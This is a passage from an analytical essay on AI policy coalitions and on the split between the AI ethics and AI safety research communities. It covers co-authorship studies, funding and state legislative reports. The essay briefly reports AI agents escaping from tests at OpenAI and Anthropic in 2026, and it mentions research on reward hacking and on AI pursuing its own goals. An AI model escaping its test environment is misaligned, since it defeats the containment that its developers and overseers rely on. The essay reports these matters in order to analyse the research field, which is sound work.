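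These results are weak evidence about AI, because Republicans lost almost everywhere. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, called the election by some measures the Democrats' best result since Watergate, and concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. This does not necessarily conflict with an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, because a voter can care about an issue and still vote for the same party as before. The question also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because they worry about their electricity bills or neighbourhoods.

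The ballot measures are better evidence, because voters were deciding directly on data centres. Gage counted 41 local measures, 40 of which went against the industry. Hashim cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If that happened, people worried about power bills might unintentionally slow AI down more than any safety law yet passed.

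Hashim also thought that strong federal legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. The Democrats' majorities do not determine what such a law would contain. Trahan, a Democrat, helped write both House bills that would override state laws, but a formal commission of House Democrats rejected the first.

### What brought the groups together

Baum expected the two camps to find common ground on medium-term issues. SB 53 and RAISE address such issues, since they regulate today's largest developers with more capable models in mind. But few of the presentist supporters seem to have backed the bills because of those models. Actors, unions and bereaved parents had separate complaints about technology companies, and the bills offered a way to make such companies more accountable.

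| Campaign | What most supporters shared | Where agreement ended |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Distrust of large AI companies | The bill did little about present uses |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Support for disclosure and whistleblowers | How much to concede to the companies |
| Defence of state laws | A threat to every group's own law | Which laws Congress could override, and in return for what |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Opposition to building superintelligence now | Whether superintelligence is a real prospect |
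| 2026 elections | Opposition to the industry's candidates and data centres | What a federal law should contain |

A common opponent explains more of these cases than a common issue does. The largest coalition formed against the moratorium because it threatened every member at once and opposing it required no shared plan. A common opponent also explains why Anthropic was an ally when it supported SB 53 and an opponent a year later, when it circulated a bill that would have overridden that law.

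Harm to children brought parents into the campaign for RAISE and had earlier made children's safety an issue in the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring. It also made child-safety laws so popular that later preemption proposals exempted them. The exemption protects children, but it also gives child-safety groups one less reason to keep fighting preemption.

The next Congress could strain the remaining alliance further. If it offered a bill that established licensed auditors and a power to block dangerous models, but overrode the states' frontier laws, many AI safety groups might accept because the bill would give them more than SB 53 does. Civil rights groups and unions would gain little from it, and they would have to decide whether to keep opposing a bill that left their own state laws intact.

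## What still separates the two research communities

The coalitions that supported SB 53 and defended state laws consisted mainly of campaigners, unions and parents. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety work together much less. They mostly publish with others in their own field, and they disagree about evidence, priorities and power, as they would even if they focused on the same time horizon.

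### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured collaboration between the two communities in December 2025. They searched 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences since 2020 for 216 safety and ethics terms, such as "reward hacking" and "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about other topics, leaving 6,442. They classified an author as a safety author if every matching term in their papers came from the safety list, as an ethics author if every term came from the ethics list, and otherwise as mixed.

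Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In this study it is the share of co-author links that join two authors from the same community, which was 83.1 per cent. Out of 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors, and 17 join one of each. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, roughly half the links would cross between the communities.

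The 83.1 per cent figure seems to leave out the people most likely to work across the two fields. Safety authors had 73.5 per cent of their links with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2 per cent with other ethics authors. These percentages fit the overall figure if the calculation ignores links to mixed authors, who made up 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. An author needs only one term from the other list to count as mixed, so some may know little about the other field. Still, the figure describes specialists, and specialists in most neighbouring fields probably also write mainly within their own field. Roytburg and Miller did not measure another pair of fields for comparison.

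Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors in the co-authorship network. Two authors are one step apart if they have written a paper together, and two steps apart if they share a co-author. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 per cent were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random across the same network. The gap is real but modest, and the figure is low partly because ethics authors are not well connected to anyone. Only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors were connected within five steps, compared with 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety authors. At seven steps, pairs from different communities were about as well connected as pairs from the same one.

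Contact between the two communities appears to depend on a few prolific researchers, but mostly because such researchers hold the whole network together, as they do in many sciences. The 1 per cent of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the communities, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection is fragile. But when the ethics and safety labels are shuffled among authors, the same 1 per cent still lie on 52.9 per cent of the paths, so only about five percentage points of the concentration are related to the divide between ethics and safety.

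### Four ways of treating the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what papers contain instead of who wrote them. Their study, published in March 2026 and since revised, covers 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes.

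| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

A confrontational paper might argue that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems often lack. A coexisting paper mentions the other field's concerns alongside its own without discussing the arguments for them. A bridging paper treats one problem as belonging to both fields, for example by using a safety technique to study whose values a model should follow. AI ethics papers were more than four times as likely as AI safety papers to be confrontational, while AI safety papers were about twice as likely to be coexisting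 or bridging.

The two researchers checked the model's scores by hand for 272 papers, including all 172 that it had first placed outside disengagement. Their agreement with the model was poor to moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures partly reflect how persuasive the model's reasons were.

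They also checked only 100 of the papers the model had classified as disengaged. If even 2 per cent of all the papers in that category were misclassified, the three small modes would contain about 230 papers instead of 163. This would hardly change the main finding, that most papers don't engage with the other field, but it makes comparisons among the small modes uncertain.

"Disengagement" is also a harsher word than the scores justify. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores show only that a paper does not discuss them. A paper may leave them out because they are irrelevant to its topic. For example, someone who works on recognising road signs in fog has no reason to mention hiring software.

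### What both communities study

The two communities ask different questions about the subjects they share.

| Topic | What AI ethics papers tend to ask | What AI safety papers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who is accountable when a system does harm? | Is the system reliable throughout its use? |
| Transparency | Can the person affected understand and challenge a decision? | Can researchers see what a model is doing inside and control it? |
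| Openly available models | Who is liable for them, and who can afford to use them? | Who might misuse them? |
| Human values | Whose values count, and who was consulted? | How can a model learn people's preferences and follow them? |

The two communities engage with each other most directly on values. Roughly a third of the bridging and confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, and a similar share deal with training models on human preferences. Each topic appears in about a tenth of the disengaged papers. Some of the confrontational papers question whether anyone can combine contested values into a single target for a machine. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers studies how models withstand attacks, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

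Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest several subjects for joint work. The largest is what tests of AI can establish, since about three-quarters of the papers outside disengagement in both fields concern the evidence behind safety claims. Another is how one community's safeguards affect the other's aims. For instance, methods that stop language models from producing toxic speech have made the models more biased against marginalised groups.

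The ethics papers that bridge the two fields rarely discuss public oversight, although it looks like an obvious third subject. Only 1 of these 21 papers deals with matters such as audits and incident reporting, compared with 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields. AI ethics researchers are still interested in oversight, since 7 of their 26 confrontational papers discuss it, but they seem more inclined to raise it when opposing AI safety than when seeking common ground with it.

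*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an earlier review by the same two researchers, covers 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety found in a November 2023 search. The largest group dealt with errors caused by noisy or unusual data. Only a few papers, in the smallest group, discussed existential risk directly. The researchers therefore argue for defining AI safety more broadly to include ordinary engineering, partly because people who reject predictions of extinction may otherwise resist safety measures altogether.

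The result depends on the search terms and sources. The search included "robust" as well as "safe", which brings in a great deal of ordinary machine learning, and it left out the online forums where people debate existential risk most. But the result shows that much of the technical work on safety concerns systems that already exist. That work is closer to AI ethics in time frame but not much closer in subject, because a classifier that copes well with bad data may still treat people unfairly.

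### What counts as evidence

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which brings both communities together. Participants rated four dangers, including the loss of human skills, biased decisions and human extinction. Researchers from different disciplines largely agreed on how serious each was, and rated biased decisions and extinction as the higher risks.

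The researchers disagreed more about how to investigate the issues. Technical researchers saw less advantage than social scientists did in studying people through methods such as interviews or fieldwork, and they collaborated least with other disciplines. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A social scientist complained of an "obsession with scaling" and said a careful researcher could learn a lot from ten people.

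Cost reinforces the preference. One participant estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of people and AI after losing a grant. Young researchers who need publications have good reason to choose the cheaper method, whatever they think of the other. The survey may also have understated the differences, because people who attend a conference meant to unite the fields are probably more open to each other's methods than their colleagues are.

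The two communities disagree more deeply about how much evidence a danger needs before it deserves attention. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial calling for an end to talk of "AI doomsday" and for serious discussion of "actual risks". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, appeals to a principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the argument that advanced AI would seek power. It puts the burden of proof on those who make that argument, holding that unprecedented political concern calls for a correspondingly strong argument.

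The disagreement over extinction risk is hard to resolve because there is no record of past cases from which to estimate its probability. If AI has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8 million, which would justify a great deal of effort. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected number is 8,000. AI safety researchers tend to conclude that the possibility of the higher figure is reason enough to act. Many AI ethics researchers conclude that a risk should not take priority over documented harm when its estimated size can change a thousandfold on a guess.

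The two principles are compatible up to a point. A low bar is reasonable for studying a danger, because study takes few resources, and a higher bar is reasonable for measures that place heavy burdens on other people. Much of the argument is about measures that fall between these two, such as licensing, where the two sides also disagree about who would bear the burden.

### Whose interests come first

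In 2024 Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known attack on the values behind AI safety. They argued that the pursuit of AGI grew out of several overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose roots they traced to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, people in these movements put an imagined future population ahead of the people AI companies already exploit. They also argued that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and wanted developers to build systems with a defined purpose instead.

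The charge fits some founders of the field better than it fits the field today, and many AI safety researchers are not longtermists. An idea's origins also do not show whether it is true. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that caricatures survive because the fields ignore each other, such as the beliefs that all AI safety researchers are longtermists and that AI ethics researchers deny what AI can do. A person who does not value future generations can still worry about a disaster that may happen within a few years, since it would kill people alive now, including those whom AI ethics researchers want to protect.

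But these replies leave open Gebru and Torres's question of who decides which people's problems come first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks it on behalf of poorer countries. One of its authors had earlier accused wealthy parties in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The paper gives the example of misinformation campaigns in Kenya, which did serious damage even before modern chatbots. It objects to treating existential risk as the most important risk, though it does not dismiss it. It also finds the usual lists of immediate harms inadequate for the global South, so its criticism applies to AI ethics as well.

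In 2023, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher distinguished evaluating particular risks from the politics of risk, which includes the question of who gains when one danger gets attention. A person can believe both that OpenAI benefits from talk of extinction and that extinction is a serious possibility. Sætra and Danaher warned that if the two communities could not have both discussions, short-term and long-term risks alike might go unmanaged. Their distinction would improve many arguments, but it would not make the communities agree on priorities, because two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to spend the next million dollars on defendants in Florida or on preventing a catastrophe.

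### Uncontrolled systems or concentrated power

AI safety researchers usually ask whether anyone will be able to control advanced AI, while AI ethics researchers ask who already controls AI and what they do with it. The same event can support both concerns. When AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, a safety researcher could see an early sign of machines that nobody can contain, while an ethics researcher could see two rich companies that had been careless with other people's computers.

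The difference matters most when a remedy for one problem makes the other worse. If only three companies were allowed to train the most capable models, under strict security, fewer people could steal or misuse a model, and inspectors would have only three companies to check. But those companies would decide what everyone else may use and at what price. If anyone could download the models instead, small businesses and universities would no longer depend on those companies, but nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous.

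Among papers outside the disengagement mode, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found significant differences between modes on only one of 15 themes, openness. Many of the coexisting and bridging papers discuss openness in terms of misuse and staged release. Some bridging papers also raise concerns about power, such as a company suddenly withdrawing access to a model that others rely on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that technical answers to this disagreement are still missing. There may be no purely technical answer, because someone has to decide who gets access even if the system for staged access is perfectly secure.

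Both communities could agree to oppose the attempt to build AGI. Gebru and Torres already oppose it, and so do the many AI safety researchers who signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence. In principle, this makes the issue ideal for an incompletely theorized agreement. But AI ethics researchers who see warnings about superintelligence as advertising cannot simply set aside the other side's reasons, because those reasons are what they object to.

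### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

In 2016, Kate Crawford complained that worry about future AI distracts from present harms. This became a common argument after the open letters of 2023. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed the argument step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is partly a reply from the AI safety side.

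In their version of the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to make laws for AI that does not yet exist. The argument's conclusion is that such talk distracts from real harms if it has these effects.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute each effect. They think the success of ChatGPT explains the investment better. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down, so power and money may be the real cause of such dominance. Companies do respond to present problems that damage their brands. In 2024, for example, Google took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. As for politicians, Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. Swoboda and colleagues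 add that attention is not always a fixed quantity, and that concern about one danger of AI may draw attention to others.

These replies work well against the claim that talk of extinction caused everything its critics dislike, but less well against the claim that it did some harm. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are possible, and their political evidence ends in 2024. Since then, the British institute has stopped working on bias, and the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk AI while enforcing those on the most capable models. Neither change shows that worry about extinction was the cause, although a critic could cite both as examples of distraction. The British government was mainly interested in national security, and the EU blamed late technical standards.

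Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument by experiment. They ran three online surveys in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits, each in five headlines with short introductions. The fourth group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the tone would be the same for every topic.

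Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later surveys also how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. Headlines about existential risk raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first survey, and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the rating of its capability to cause immediate harm, and in the first survey they raised it by 0.18 points. Whatever they had read, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

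One result did point towards distraction. In the second survey, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. There was no such drop in the larger third survey, so chance is the most likely explanation.

The study supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn in *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong commentary that took it to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiment measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, whereas critics of AI safety complain about years of news coverage. More importantly, a person can rate two dangers highly at the same time, but a foundation cannot give the same dollar to two groups, and a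 committee cannot hold two hearings in the same hour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Money and lawmakers' time

The two communities have unequal funding. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for its work on existential risk. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, a leading AI ethics group, $1.33 million over three years.

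Unequal funding does not prove that one side took money from the other. The institute's fortune came from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, donated in 2021, and there is no sign that he would otherwise have given it to AI ethics. The Ford Foundation's grant was worth about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant to the same group, so at least one important funder increased its support while talk of extinction was at its height. In November 2023, ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

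To show that AI safety diverts money from AI ethics, someone would have to find funders who cut ethics grants to pay for safety work. Nobody seems to have published a study that does this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study, although they think it may be one of the main causes of hostility between the fields. Unequal funding can do damage even without diversion, because the better-funded field can pay for more researchers, conferences and meetings with officials.

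The evidence on lawmakers is better. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, compared reports by AI committees in 18 American states with research papers on AI's risks.

| Risk | Share of committee reports that mention it | Share of research papers that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| False or misleading information | 44% | 37% |
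| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Concentration of power | 16% | 41% |
| AI that pursues its own goals against people's | 0% | 48% |

The last row suggests that existential risk is not crowding out present harms in these states. None of the committees discussed the central worry of AI safety, and most discussed discrimination. Concentrated power, which matters a great deal to many AI ethics researchers, also received little attention.

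The committees seem to have been more interested in what AI could do for their states. Eleven of the 18 reports gave economic growth as a reason for studying AI, and overall the committees discussed benefits in more depth than risks. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry. Both research communities may therefore be losing more of lawmakers' attention to the promise of new jobs and cheaper services than to each other.

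These reports cover only part of American politics, and a mention in a report is a crude measure of attention. National and international bodies have moved the other way. The main AI safety bill before Congress concerns the largest developers, and the latest International AI Safety Report has no separate section on bias. The distraction argument looks wrong for state committees but more plausible for institutions that deal with the most advanced models. Nobody has shown what caused the change in those institutions, however.

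### The case against bridging

Most people who study the divide want to narrow it. Roytburg and Miller recommend shared tests, conference sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, and research that combines the fields' methods. For example, AI safety researchers' tools for looking inside a model could help audit it for discrimination, and AI ethics researchers know how to involve the public in deciding which values a model should follow.

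Keeping the fields separate can also protect against shared mistakes. Suppose two groups examine a model and each misses 20 per cent of its serious faults. If they work independently with different methods, together they will miss only 4 per cent. If they merge and adopt one method, they may miss 20 per cent again. Real groups are never fully independent, so the benefit would be smaller. The same reasoning applies to theories as well as tests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that independent lines of inquiry may be worth keeping, and that a forced synthesis could weaken them.

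They also defend confrontation in some circumstances. It can expose assumptions that people leave unquestioned when they collaborate politely, such as whose work counts as serious and how wealth influences the subjects people study. Gebru and Torres's paper did this, despite any faults in its history. But neither side learns anything when confrontation consists of attacks on people's motives.

A more practical fear is that AI safety, currently the stronger partner, will absorb the weaker one. One researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues said of the IASEAI conference that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another found its attempts at bridging superficial. Roytburg and Miller add that the association's call for papers still puts safety and ethics into separate tracks. Bo and colleagues also warn of "human-washing", in which technical researchers add a few human participants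 to a study to make it look well grounded, without learning how to do such research properly.

Campaigners could use AI ethics in a similar way. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public. Based on message tests with 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. An AI ethics researcher might welcome the publicity but wonder whether campaigners who took up unemployment because the message tested well would still care about it after winning a law on superintelligence.

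Absorption could hurt AI safety too. If the field becomes as broad as *AI Safety for Everyone* recommends, funders could count a lot of useful work on noisy data as safety research, while the few people studying loss of control find it harder to get money. A merged field would have to choose between subjects that now have their own conferences and reviewers, and the less favoured subject could lose out when priorities change, as happened at the British institute.

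The danger is smaller if the communities cooperate only on particular problems, which is all that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh claim their data support. Even then, it matters how the communities combine their standards. Roytburg and Miller suggest a test that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. If the test averaged the two results, a developer could make up for discrimination with better security. Requiring a model to pass each part separately would prevent this, so neither community would have to trust the other to protect its concerns.
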